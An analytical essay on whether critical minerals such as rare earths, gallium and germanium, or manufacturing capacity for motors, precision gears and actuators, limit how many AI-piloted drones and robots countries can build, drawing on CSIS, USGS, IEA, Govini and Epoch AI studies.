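# Critical minerals and robot parts as limits on AI-enabled military power

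## What autonomous weapons are made of, and what it means for an input to be a bottleneck

Autonomous weapons are drones, ground robots, vessels and munitions that carry out part or all of their task without continuous human control. Software does some of the pilot's work, such as holding a course when jamming cuts the radio link, picking out a vehicle in the camera image, or steering the last stretch to the target. Full autonomy is still uncommon. Tollast (2025) reported in *Drones*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, that in late 2025 only a small percentage of the tactical drones in the war in Ukraine could lock on to a target by themselves, though new single-board computers were making the feature easier to add.

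Software that flies one drone can be copied to fly another, but each drone has to be manufactured with its own motors, battery, chips and lenses. China makes most of the world's supply of several of these parts, or of the metals in them. Analysts disagree about what limits the number of machines that AI could pilot. Some point to minerals, some to the factories that turn minerals into parts, and some to computing power and the AI itself. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what the machines contain.

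### Inside a small attack drone

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap quadcopter whose pilot sees through its camera. DroneLife (2026) lists its parts as frame, motors, flight controller, camera, antennas and transmitters, each of which a builder can swap without redesigning the rest. The drone also needs a battery and speed controllers.

The motors contain the rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals. In a brushless motor, electronics switch current through fixed copper coils, and the changing magnetic field pushes against permanent magnets on the part that spins. Drone makers use neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets because stronger magnets give more turning force for the same weight. Neodymium and praseodymium make the magnets strong, and manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium, two of the "heavy" rare earths,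 to maintain that strength at high temperatures. The amounts are tiny, roughly 5 to 15 grams per small motor, according to *The Drone Supply Chain War*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

Power comes from a lithium-ion or lithium-polymer battery pack. Ukrainian workshops have assembled their own packs since 2023, but with cells from China and South Korea, according to the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a Ukrainian study of where drone parts come from. Earlier in the supply chain, CSIS estimates that China accounts for about two-thirds of the world's lithium processing and more than 70% of the graphite for battery anodes.

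The flight controller is a small circuit board that uses the pilot's radio commands and readings from its own gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out what each motor should do. The speed controllers then supply each motor with the matching current. The flight controller's chips are ordinary silicon of an older generation, so exotic minerals are not a constraint. But the Snake Island Institute found that only China makes one of them, the AT7456E, which displays speed, altitude and battery level over the pilot's video. American and European firms use programmable chips instead, which cost much more and are harder to fit in.

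Autonomous weapons use gallium in their radios. Gallium arsenide and gallium nitride carry electrons faster than silicon and tolerate more heat and voltage, which suits them to amplifying high-frequency signals. CSIS counts gallium nitride amplifiers among the critical parts of military drones, but radar and electronic warfare systems use much more gallium. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole) cites experts who say that a single battery of the American THAAD missile defence system contains about 77 kilograms. Silicon can sometimes replace gallium compounds in weaker transmitters. *Gallium*, the US Geological Survey's yearly summary for the metal (Schnebele, 2026), notes that silicon amplifiers compete with gallium arsenide in mid-range mobile phones, while many defence uses have no effective substitute. A gallium shortage would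 therefore probably affect the radars used to detect drones before it affected the cheapest drones.

Thermal cameras, which are used to find people and engines in the dark, usually need germanium, unlike daylight cameras, because ordinary glass blocks the infrared light that people and engines give off. That light is strong at wavelengths around 10 micrometres. According to S&P Global's *Germanium Market Report* (2026), germanium passes infrared up to about 14 micrometres and silicon only up to about 7. At least four Ukrainian firms now build thermal cameras, but two of them depend on Chinese lenses and sensors, and by some estimates roughly 90% of the thermal imagers on sale in Ukraine are Chinese. Germanium's largest use worldwide is in the core of optical fibre. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both fly FPV drones that unspool a fibre behind them, because jammers cannot disrupt a signal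 inside a cable.

The remaining part is the airframe, which is usually made of carbon fibre. Ukraine has had less trouble making airframes at home than any other part. More than 85% of the manufacturers in the Snake Island Institute's survey built their own frames and hulls or bought them from Ukrainian firms, though the carbon fibre was often imported.

Estimates of the Chinese share of components in Ukrainian drones vary widely. A Ukrainian supplier told the Financial Times that China provides about 85% of the components in Ukraine's FPV drones, a figure repeated in DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026). *Ukraine has reached a new stage in drone production*, a brief news item in The Public, puts the Chinese share at about 38% for Ukrainian-made drones in 2025 and credits the figure to the Snake Island Institute and an industry council. Part of the gap may come from how components are counted,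 since a motor wound in Kyiv around Chinese magnets can count as either Ukrainian or Chinese. The Snake Island Institute itself warned that much of Ukraine's domestic production is assembly of imported parts and materials.

Larger machines need more of the parts and materials found in a quadcopter, and some that it lacks. Big drones with fuel engines use aluminium-silicon-copper pistons and steel or titanium valve parts, and metal airframes use titanium and aluminium-lithium alloys. A guided missile has actuators, the small drive units that turn its fins, and may carry an infrared or radar seeker. A legged robot has an actuator at every powered joint, so it needs many more motors than a quadcopter, usually with precision gears.

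### From ore to part

No company mines gallium for its own sake. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains an average of 50 parts per million of gallium. When an alumina refinery dissolves bauxite in hot caustic soda, the gallium dissolves too and builds up in the liquid as it circulates. To recover the gallium, the refinery's owner has to add a separate circuit, normally with ion-exchange resins that bind gallium and let the rest pass. The product is low-purity, or "primary", gallium. A second plant purifies it, a third combines it with arsenic or nitrogen and makes wafers, and a chip factory turns the wafers into amplifiers. Some gallium is instead added to the NdFeB magnets in motors to help them resist heat and demagnetisation. Magnets account for 36% of world gallium demand, according to S&P Global's *Gallium Market Report* (2026).

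Germanium comes from the residues of zinc smelting and from the flue dust of certain coals. Processors first make a concentrate and treat it with chlorine, which yields germanium tetrachloride, a liquid they can purify by distillation. Fibre makers can use the purified tetrachloride, but lenses require further steps. Water converts the tetrachloride to germanium dioxide, which is then reduced to metal. Zone refining purifies the metal by moving a narrow molten band along the bar so that impurities collect at one end. The metal is then grown into a crystal, which an optics firm cuts and polishes.

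Gallium and germanium are by-products of refining other metals. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy and mineral supply, describes such metals as less responsive to price and demand for this reason. If the gallium price doubles, no aluminium company refines twice as much bauxite. Supply can also fall when production of the main metal stops. *Germanium*, the Geological Survey's companion summary (Tolcin, 2026), reports that a zinc mine in Tennessee with germanium in its ore suspended work in November 2023, and that a smelter in Clarksville stopped making germanium concentrate from that ore as a result. Higher prices can still increase supply to some extent. Most alumina and zinc refineries whose ore contains gallium never recover it, and S&P Global estimates that if those outside China did, they could produce more than three times current world output.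 To do so, they would need recovery equipment and a gallium price high enough to pay for it.

Rare earths have a longer chain, and it does begin at mines that dig for them. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* sets out the stages:

1. Mining. The mine extracts the ore, crushes and mills it, and concentrates the useful minerals.
2. Separation. A chemical plant splits the mixed concentrate into the oxides of single elements. The IEA calls this the technical core of the business: the elements are so alike that each pass through the process separates neighbours only slightly, and a plant needs a great many passes.
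3. Metal. Electrolysis cells turn the oxide into metal.
4. Alloy. A furnace melts the metal together with iron and boron, a caster cools the melt into thin strips, and mills grind the strips to powder.
5. Sintering. A press squeezes the powder inside a magnetic field, so that the grains line up, and an oven heats the block until the grains fuse. For magnets that will run hot, some makers then diffuse a little dysprosium or terbium along the boundaries between grains.
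6. Magnetising. After cutting and coating, a strong pulse of magnetic field makes the finished piece a magnet.

China's share varies a good deal by stage. The newest refining figure comes from the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* puts China's 2025 mine output at 270,000 tonnes, and Light Metal Age, a trade magazine, puts the world total at 390,000 tonnes.

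| Material | Stage | China's share of the world | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | Mining, all rare earths | about 69% | 2025 | Congressional Research Service, Light Metal Age |
| Rare earths | Mining, the four magnet metals | 60% | 2024 | IEA |
| Rare earths | Refining | 85%, down from over 90% in 2023 | 2025 | IEA |
| Rare earths | Sintered permanent magnets | 94% | 2024 | IEA |
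| Gallium | Primary (low-purity) metal | 99% | 2025 | Schnebele |
| Gallium | High-purity refining capacity | 62% | 2024 | S&P Global |
| Germanium | Primary metal | 91% | 2025 | S&P Global |

Rare earth refining and magnet making are both more concentrated than mining, so a country can own a rare earth mine and still buy its magnets from China. China's current share of magnet making is fairly recent, since it made only about half the world's sintered magnets in 2005. The IEA finds that the tightest constraints outside China are in manufacturing magnets and in turning oxides into metals and alloys.

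Gallium has the opposite pattern, with supply tightest at the first step, primary production, and looser after it. Purifying plants in other countries mostly need Chinese primary gallium, which limits how much the looser supply helps. The germanium figure is the least certain of the set. Tolcin names China as the leading producer but gives no percentage, because most producers do not publish their output.

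Geology explains little of China's lead in mineral production. China was the top producer of 39 mineral commodities in 2023, and its share of production reached 98% for gallium, but its share of world reserves ranged only from 20% to 52%, according to the USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026). Gallium plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan closed between 2013 and 2016, although their ore had not run out. S&P Global attributes the end of gallium recovery in Hungary and Kazakhstan to economics.

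### The bottleneck formula

A market share by itself does not show that a material limits anything. For that one has to compare the supply of each input with the amount each machine needs. If a design uses its inputs in fixed proportions, the number of machines a producer can build is

**output = the minimum, over all inputs, of (amount available ÷ amount needed per unit)**

In what economists call a Leontief production function, inputs are needed in fixed proportions. The bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input with the lowest ratio of available supply to the amount needed per unit of output. It runs out first, and adding more of the other inputs does not increase output.

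Take a factory that builds drones with thermal cameras, with invented round numbers for one month:

| Input | Needed per drone | Available | Enough for | Cost per drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 40 g | 400 kg | 10,000 drones | $4 |
| Thermal camera | 1 | 15,000 | 15,000 drones | $250 |
| Flight electronics | 1 set | 25,000 | 25,000 drones | $50 |
| Battery | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 drones | $60 |
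| AI pilot | 1 copy | unlimited | no limit | $0 |

The factory can build only 10,000 drones because it has only enough magnets for that many. Magnets make up about 1% of the cost of the listed parts, while the camera makes up more than two-thirds. Doubling the supply of cameras would not increase output, but doubling the supply of magnets would raise it to 15,000, at which point cameras would become the bottleneck.

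Real supply chains show the same difference between scarcity and cost. Rare earths make up around 40% of the cost of a permanent magnet but less than 1% of the value of a car, and the IEA calculates that tripling rare earth prices would make a car 0.1% more expensive. One of Tollast's interviewees thought a drone buyer could insist on magnets from outside China, at ten times the cost. In the example above, that adds $36 to the cost of a $364 drone, which an army at war would readily pay. Production therefore usually stops because no seller has enough of an input at any price, or because the only seller refuses to sell, and seldom because a scarce input is expensive.

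The AI pilot is never the minimum in this table, because anyone can copy the software. The chip it runs on can't be copied that way, so it belongs with the flight electronics. The formula counts machines and doesn't measure how good the pilot is, even though 10,000 drones that find their targets are worth more than 10,000 that miss.

The fixed proportions are a simplification too. Designers can lower the amount needed per unit, for instance by leaving the thermal camera off drones that fly only by day. The amount available can also change, since it depends on who else is buying. Carmakers want the same magnets, but a government can outbid them or order suppliers to serve the military first. *Chained to China*, from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, describes a supply chain as most vulnerable when dependence on China is high, substitution is hard,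 other suppliers are missing or open to Chinese pressure, the product is a necessary part of something important, new production takes long to start, and stockpiling is difficult. The conditions on dependence and other suppliers concern the amount available, and the one on substitution concerns the amount needed per unit. The last two are about time, which the formula leaves out.

### Three horizons

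The supply of some inputs grows much faster than the supply of others, so the bottleneck a month after a cut-off may not be the bottleneck five years later.

Over weeks to months, producers rely on existing stocks of metal, magnets and motors. Schnebele estimates that American gallium users held about 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025 and had used about 19,000 kilograms during the year. At that rate, the stock would last a little over nine weeks without deliveries. Switching suppliers is often too slow to help in that time. Motors and batteries from American makers can take six months or more to arrive, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Rebuilding the Supply Chain*.

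Companies can build or extend factories, including motor lines and magnet plants, in one to three years. Adding a gallium circuit to an existing alumina refinery fits the same timescale, even though it produces a mineral. Powers-Riggs and colleagues expected the new gallium projects with US government backing to reach full capacity in mid-2027 at the earliest. Projects can take longer if machinery is hard to get. For the step that diffuses heavy rare earths into a magnet, the IEA knows of one equipment supplier outside China, which reportedly charges more than ten times as much as Chinese suppliers and takes longer to deliver.

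New mines and refineries take five years or more to build, so the supply of ore and separated oxides changes little in less time than that. The IEA projects that the largest producer's share of rare earth refining will fall from 85% to 70% by 2035 if every planned project opens on time. Outside China, planned refineries could by then handle about two-thirds of the expected mine output, but planned magnet plants could handle only a third. On present plans, countries trying to do without Chinese magnets will be short of magnet factories for longer than they are short of ore.

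## The case that minerals are the limit

Several American and British security analysts think that control over materials will decide how many autonomous weapons a country can field. *The Drone Supply Chain War*, which CSIS published in December 2025, states this view most plainly. Its authors are Macdonald Amoah and Morgan Bazilian, who study mineral supply, and Jahara Matisek and Katrina Schweiker, both US Air Force officers. The paper concludes that America's ability to fight future wars will depend on who controls the materials for mass production, not on algorithms or autonomous weapons. It argues that military leaders pay too much attention to airframes, autonomy and AI, and too little to chemistry and metallurgy.

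Fewer people have reached this view independently than the number of publications suggests. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek also wrote an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, and co-wrote a ranking of scarce defence materials. A separate team at CSIS studied gallium, William Matthews wrote about rare earths for the London institute Chatham House, and the data firm Govini counted weapon parts.

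### How the argument runs

A weapon can depend on a metal even if it contains very little of it. According to CSIS's gallium brief, *Beyond Rare Earths*, the world uses less than 700 tonnes of gallium a year, compared with 25.9 million tonnes of copper. Yet the US Navy's SPY-6 radar, the Army's LTAMDS radar and the F-35 fighter's upgraded radar all rely on gallium nitride chips, which let a smaller radar track targets farther away and in finer detail. The Modern War Institute article adds that civilian industry may cope by substituting other materials, while defence cannot. The article gives no figures for this, but the Geological Survey's gallium summary supports the claim.

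The supply of by-product metals also responds weakly to higher prices. USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimates the price elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%, at 0.40 for gallium and 0.69 for germanium. If the gallium price doubled, output would therefore grow by only about a third (2^0.40 ≈ 1.32), and growth would stop once existing plants reached capacity.

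New gallium plants face two further obstacles. The cheapest recovery process needs a special resin, and the Chinese company Sunresin makes as much as 90% of the world's supply. Industry sources reported in 2025 that exports of the resin had stopped. Investors also risk China flooding the market and pushing the price below their costs. CSIS still thinks the problem can be solved at modest expense, and counts planned projects outside China that could add up to 170 tonnes a year, about 24% of world supply. *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West*, from the Payne Institute, which Bazilian directs, likewise describes the G7 countries' recoverable gallium and germanium as significant compared with demand, provided that governments support production. So the claim that supply cannot surge holds for the first years of a cut-off and weakens after that.

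Next comes China's control of refining. Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues (2025), in *These Materials Could Cripple America's Defense Industrial Base*, call a material a chokepoint if it meets five conditions:

- a few countries dominate its mining or refining;
- weapons directly depend on it;
- substitutes perform worse;
- new plants take long to build and cost a lot;
- a government has recently used it for leverage, for instance through export licences.

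They place gallium, battery chemicals, tungsten and graphite in the first tier of risk on this test and germanium in the second, using scores that rank the materials but don't measure how much riskier one is than another. They find that most problems arise in refining, purifying and alloying, and few arise in mining. They expect well-targeted funding to close the gaps in two to four years.

Buying from a third country gives less protection than trade statistics imply. The United States never imported most of its low-purity gallium directly from China, which made its supply look diverse, but the Japanese and German firms that sold to it depended on Chinese metal. When China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 (a ban it later suspended), it also forbade resale through other countries. A Japanese refiner that kept an American customer then risked losing its only source.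 By May 2025 China's export controls had left foreign buyers short of gallium, and it cost $687 a kilogram in Rotterdam, over 150% more than before the first controls. The price inside China had fallen because producers there had too much.

The fourth step is that the Pentagon does not know where its materials come from. The CSIS drone essay reports that the department cannot trace many critical suppliers below its main contractors, so a drone labeled "Made in America" may have Chinese magnets in its motors or Chinese foil in its batteries. Without that information, the department cannot tell which production line a shortage would stop first or which materials to stockpile. The lack of information also weakens the case for a mineral limit, because outsiders cannot check which weapons would go unbuilt.

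Finally, war multiplies demand. Peacetime orders may need little metal, but an army at war has to replace the drones it loses every day. RUSI (2025) reported that Ukraine planned to buy millions of FPV and interceptor drones by 2026. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek cite unclassified war games in which American forces use up many of their munitions within a week of fighting over Taiwan. Matthews (2025), in *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington's military primacy*, argues that the ability to sustain an adequate force will be decisive in a long war. He adds that a shortage of rare earths would make it harder for the United States to close its production gap with China. But he also says that China has a decisive lead in manufacturing even if it restricts no exports. If factory capacity already limits American production more than mineral supply does, extra dysprosium would not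 increase output.

The CSIS paper applies this reasoning to five areas of drone production, but it fits only some of them. For magnets and batteries, the paper identifies the main risk as dependence on China. For carbon fibre, the main risk is time, because only a few firms make the aerospace grade and none can expand output quickly. Infrared detectors and gallium nitride amplifiers come from a handful of Western chip plants that would take years to enlarge. The fifth area is logistics, including missing supplier records. Carbon fibre and detectors would be scarce in a long war even if China exported every mineral freely.

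The essay's opening claim, that every drone in the war in Ukraine depends on China, is also dated. The Vandenberg Coalition (2026), an American foreign policy group, wrote in August 2026 that Ukraine had significantly reduced its reliance on Chinese components. By then, two Ukrainian companies that say they make drones without Chinese parts were competing for Pentagon contracts. This evidence does not show that a country could build millions of drones without Chinese parts.

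### Eighty thousand parts

Much of the alarm about minerals in American weapons is based on a count by Govini, which sells supply-chain software for defence purchasing. In *From Rock to Rocket* (2025), the company looked for parts containing antimony, gallium, germanium, tungsten or tellurium. It found 80,006 such parts in 1,908 weapon systems, or 77.7% of the systems it examined. The share was highest in the Navy, at 91.6%, and lowest in the Marine Corps, at 61.7%.

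Govini then traced what it calls all the potential ways each mineral could be refined, turned into a part and sold to the Pentagon, through up to six tiers of suppliers. It counted a supply chain as dependent on China if it included at least one Chinese supplier, as 88% did. The total number of chains is unclear because the text gives more than 43,000, while the bars in the accompanying chart add up to about 30,600.

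Govini's count shows that these minerals are in most American weapon systems. To estimate how many weapons a cut-off would prevent, we would also need the amount of each mineral per weapon and the amount still on sale, and Govini gives neither. An armour-piercing round made largely of tungsten and a circuit board with a trace of gallium both count as one part. The count also includes systems long out of production, such as Nimitz-class aircraft carriers and Minuteman III nuclear missiles, which Govini lists among the most affected. A shortage could delay repairs to these systems, but there is no new construction for it to stop.

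None of the five minerals is a rare earth, so the 78% figure does not cover the neodymium or dysprosium in drone motors. Defense One nonetheless headlined its article *China's rare-earth mineral squeeze will hit the Pentagon hard*. The subheading said that more than 78% of American weapons "rely on Chinese materials", whereas Govini had called those systems "potentially affected".

Govini did find an effect on prices. In the three months after China's ban of December 2024, the Pentagon paid 6.0% more for parts containing gallium than in the preceding months, 4.5% more for parts with antimony and 1.6% more for parts with germanium. Prices for all other parts rose by 1.4%, so the germanium increase is barely distinguishable from ordinary inflation. Suppliers were evidently still delivering in those months, perhaps from stock, and the increases are small because the raw metal makes up so little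 of a part's cost. The figures don't show what would happen once any stocks ran out.

### What a cut-off would cost the economy

The Geological Survey went further than a count and modelled what would happen if China stopped exporting gallium and germanium for a year. For the 2024 study its researchers worked in three stages:

1. They subtracted China's net exports from the supply of the rest of the world, after letting buyers draw on available stocks.
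2. They calculated the price at which the remaining supply would meet demand, allowing other producers to raise output as far as their spare capacity went.
3. They entered the smaller quantity into a table of what 405 American industries buy from one another, and looked for the pattern of production closest to the old one that the remaining metal would permit. The lost value added, summed over all industries, is the loss of GDP.

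In a complete gallium cut-off, producers elsewhere run out of spare capacity. From there only the buyers can adjust, and the second stage reduces to

**quantity left ÷ quantity before = (new price ÷ old price)^ε**

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, −0.53 for gallium. At a price about 2.6 times the old one, buyers outside China manage with roughly 60% of the gallium they used before. Germanium buyers lose much less, since more producers, spare capacity and stocks exist outside China. Stocks alone could make up for the loss of 58% of China's germanium exports.

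| Complete halt to China's exports | Price outside China | Supply outside China | Loss of US GDP | Low and high estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | more than 2.5 times as high | down 39.5% | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | up 26% | down 5.5% | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both together | – | – | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

CSIS's gallium brief cites this study for a possible loss of $8 billion. That is the top of the study's range and more than twice its central estimate of about 0.013% of American GDP.

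Only 6% of the gallium loss comes from higher prices. The other 94% comes from goods that manufacturers could not make, which supports the argument from small quantities. S&P Global quoted Nedal Nassar, the study's lead author, as saying that minerals worth a fraction of a chip's value can cause billions of dollars in losses.

However, GDP is a poor measure of firepower, and it could overstate or understate the military harm from a gallium cut-off. Makers of photocopiers, toys and light bulbs are among the industries that lose most relative to their size. The model doesn't let a government redirect gallium from toy makers to radar makers, so it may overstate the military harm. But a year without a new missile defence radar would barely affect GDP and could matter a great deal in a war. The researchers also left out imported devices that contain gallium, which might become scarce too.

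USGS's *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025) gives newer estimates, based on more than 1,200 scenarios covering 84 mineral commodities. In each scenario, one country cuts off supply to the United States for a year. A Chinese gallium cut-off costs $1.4 billion and a germanium cut-off $0.8 billion. The gallium figure differs from the earlier one at least partly because the new scenario removes only what the United States itself gets from China, directly or through other countries. Cutting off tellurium, one of Govini's five minerals, causes practically no loss, and USGS recommended dropping it from the official list of critical minerals.

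The largest loss from any Chinese cut-off, $4.5 billion, comes from samarium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant samarium-cobalt magnets. Nearly half of that loss falls on makers of guided missiles and space vehicles, and another third on makers of detection and navigation instruments. This is the best economic evidence that a mineral could limit weapons production, but about half the loss consists of higher prices, which a defence ministry could pay. The price is also partly an assumption, because demand for samarium responds so little to price that USGS had to impose a ceiling, set where the metal's cost would wipe out an industry's entire value added.

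Neodymium, the main rare earth in drone motors, ranks far lower. A Chinese cut-off would cost only $383 million because other countries have begun to produce more separated light rare earths. A dysprosium cut-off would cost $1.6 billion, but missile and space vehicle makers would bear only about $10 million of that, compared with $638 million for makers of audio and video equipment. On these estimates, a rare earth cut-off would threaten missile production mainly through the loss of samarium, which small drone motors do not normally use.

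### Simulations of a ten-year cut-off

Two simulations by Wei Meng of Dhurakij Pundit University in Thailand show much larger effects. *Modeling the Path of Structural Strategic Deterrence* (Meng 2025) supposes that China sells the United States no rare earths for ten years. In the simulation, an index of American military capability falls below 50% by the fifth year, and the economy loses $35–40 billion a year. Meng wrote the paper to assist Chinese policymaking and recommends how to time the export controls.

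The fall follows from the formula. Meng assumes that the capability of each weapon system shrinks exponentially once its stocks run out:

**capability at time t = starting capability × e^(−λ(t − τ))**

Here τ is the delay before the shortage begins to have an effect, and λ is the speed of decline. A curve of this kind goes down regardless of the facts, and it leaves out new mines, redesigned parts and the possibility that a government gives the military first claim on supplies. It also treats magnets as something aircraft use up, like fuel. An F-35 keeps the magnets it already has, so a cut-off affects it only when it needs spare parts or a replacement.

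The numbers are also inconsistent. Meng sets λ for the F-35 at 0.38 and says that capability would drop to about 70% after six months. If λ is a yearly rate, the formula gives 83%, even with no delay. Meng's separate estimates for five types of weapon add up to at least $190 billion a year, several times the headline loss. AI combat platforms alone account for more than $100 billion of that.

The second simulation, in *Expert Insight-Based Modeling of Non-Kinetic Strategic Deterrence of Rare Earth Supply Disruption* (Meng, 2025), takes its variables from Meng's own answers in an interview with the head of a rare earth company, not from a database. One of the paper's three stated assumptions is that signs of military collapse can appear several years after a supply cut-off, which is what a simulation would have to demonstrate. Neither paper adds evidence about how much military capability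 the United States would lose.

### One missing part

The CSIS paper says that in wartime the loss of one precursor chemical or magnet alloy can halt production of an entire class of drones. On this view, it hardly matters that a gallium cut-off would cost only about 0.013% of GDP or that most of a missile's parts contain no gallium, because a missile without its seeker is useless.

The reply applies the bottleneck formula to a single part, and it correctly shows that a mineral shortage can stop a weapon from being built. Whether a shortage would do so depends on how much the military needs compared with what it can still get. In the Geological Survey's gallium scenario, about 60% of the usual supply remains available outside China. Weapon makers with first claim on the American share would run short only if they needed more than that share.

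A better argument for minerals as the limit is that gallium must be in the right form. USGS concedes that its model treats all forms of gallium as interchangeable, but a radar maker cannot use the low-purity metal that goes into magnets, or a wafer designed for light bulbs. Amoah and colleagues estimate that new tools for growing the crystal layers on a wafer take 18 to 30 months to qualify. During that time, a country could have enough gallium for its radars but be unable to build them because it lacked the plants to process the metal.

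## The case that motors, gears and factories are the limit

Several analysts of the robot industry think the real limit on autonomous machines is manufacturing, because motors, precision gears and the factories that make them are scarce. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed numbers. The consultancy McKinsey and SemiAnalysis, a firm best known for its research on chips, have examined the same parts. All of them write mainly about civilian robots, so their findings apply to a weapon only if it contains the parts they studied.

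### How an actuator works

An electric motor turns fast but with little force, while a robot's knee has to turn slowly and carry the robot's weight. The actuator converts one kind of motion into the other. Its drive electronics feed current to a brushless motor like those in a quadcopter. A reducer, a compact set of precision gears, lowers the motor's speed and raises its torque, or turning force. An encoder measures the joint's angle, and the electronics use that reading to correct the current, often a thousand times a second or more.

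Some joints need a straight push instead of rotation. In these, the motor turns a planetary roller screw, a threaded shaft surrounded by small threaded rollers that drive a nut along it. The rollers spread the load over many points of contact, so the screw can bear more force than a ball screw, the cheaper kind found in ordinary machine tools.

Two relations govern a rotary joint:

**joint torque = motor torque × gear ratio × efficiency**

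**joint speed = motor speed ÷ gear ratio**

If a motor produces 1 newton-metre at 3,000 revolutions a minute, a 100:1 reducer that loses 15% to friction gives the joint 85 newton-metres at 30 revolutions a minute. But Sunbeam (2025), in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*, points out that the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the ratio. At 100:1, the rotor resists a sudden push 10,000 times as strongly as it would without gears. A leg that hits the ground hard then can't give way easily, and the gear teeth take the shock.

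McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, published in April 2026, estimates that actuators make up 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts and puts the number in a typical robot's body at 20 to 40. Tesla's Optimus has 28 in its body and another 50 in its hands. A quadcopter has four motors and no reducers, because a propeller needs high speed and can sit directly on the motor's shaft.

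### Planetary, cycloidal and strain wave reducers

Robot makers choose between three main reducer designs. In a planetary reducer, the motor turns a small central gear, which rolls several "planet" gears around the inside of a toothed ring. As the planets circle, they turn the output shaft at a lower speed than the motor. One stage usually gives a reduction ratio below 10:1, and the small gaps between the teeth, known as backlash, let the joint wobble a little.

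In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft pushes a lobed disc around the inside of a ring of pins. The disc has one lobe fewer than the ring has pins, so each turn of the motor rotates the disc back by one lobe. Many lobes share the load. *Cycloidal Quasi-Direct Drive Actuator Designs with Learning-based Torque Estimation for Legged Robotics* (2024) says legged robots increasingly use these gears because they resist heavy, repeated impacts, though they also produce uneven torque and vibration. *Fault Diagnosing of Cycloidal Gear Reducer Using Statistical Features of Vibration Signal* says about 75% of industrial robot joints use them. The heavy-duty version, the rotary vector (RV) reducer, adds a planetary gear stage in front.

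A strain wave reducer, also called a harmonic drive, works by bending one of its own gears. An oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup with teeth on the outside, pressing those teeth into a rigid ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the motor moves the cup back by two teeth, a ratio of 100:1. The reducer does this in one flat stage with almost no backlash, which makes it attractive for wrists and fingers, where space is short.

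The thin cup also makes strain wave gears hard to manufacture, because it has to flex on every turn for years without cracking. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, a SemiAnalysis report (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli, Rintamaki and four others, 2026), describes a process of about 13 steps, including tooth cutting accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre and hours of heat treatment to make the steel flexible. The Japanese firm Harmonic Drive Systems took decades to perfect it. Its Chinese rival Leaderdrive has worked on it for more than 20 years, and many buyers still consider its gears less reliable.

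Money alone therefore does not produce more gears quickly. According to McKinsey, a new line needs dedicated tooling, measuring equipment and long qualification tests with each customer. McKinsey thinks roller screw production is even harder to expand, because fewer firms make the screws and they have few substitutes. Grinding machines are another obstacle. *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware*, published by China Brief in October 2025, reports that China imports about 90% of the equipment for making RV reducers, mostly from Japan. Chinese firms that want to make more reducers therefore usually have to wait for Japanese machines.

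Denain and Rivière are less worried. They note that precision gears need tolerances of micrometres, rather than the nanometres chips require, and that gear makers don't need clean rooms. Manufacturers are also looking for quicker methods. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, the head of Schaeffler's Chinese business said that the German parts maker now stamps a reducer part that the industry normally machines. He also complained that a single joint still takes dozens of bolts to assemble, according to Zhang (2026), in *世界机器人大会上，专家热议*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

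Designers can also avoid most of the gears that are hard to make. Unitree, the Chinese market leader in four-legged and humanoid robots, uses a large motor with a small planetary gearbox, at a ratio below 20:1. Many suppliers can cut such gears on common machines. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, these actuators are 95–98% efficient, compared with 85–90% for strain wave types, and cost up to 80% less. *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* (2025) adds that strain wave gears lose so much energy to friction that the joint needs a separate torque sensor, which is another scarce part.

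The design also makes motors run hotter. With less gearing, a motor draws more current to hold the same load, and heat rises with the square of the current. Early versions of Unitree's G1 humanoid could hold 2 kilograms at arm's length for only a few seconds before they had to cool down. The current version holds 5 kilograms for about a minute. The design also calls for bigger motors, which generally need more copper and magnet material, so it reduces a robot's dependence on gear grinding but increases its dependence on magnet production.

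### How fast production could grow

Denain and Rivière asked how many robots the world could build if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and funding were unlimited. They assumed that demand would surge at the end of 2027. The last two columns show their estimates of yearly output by the end of 2030.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 | Ceiling from existing parts supply | Achievable by end of 2030 | Harder but plausible |
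|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 500,000 a year | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months | 750,000 a year | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – | – |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – | – |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | – | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

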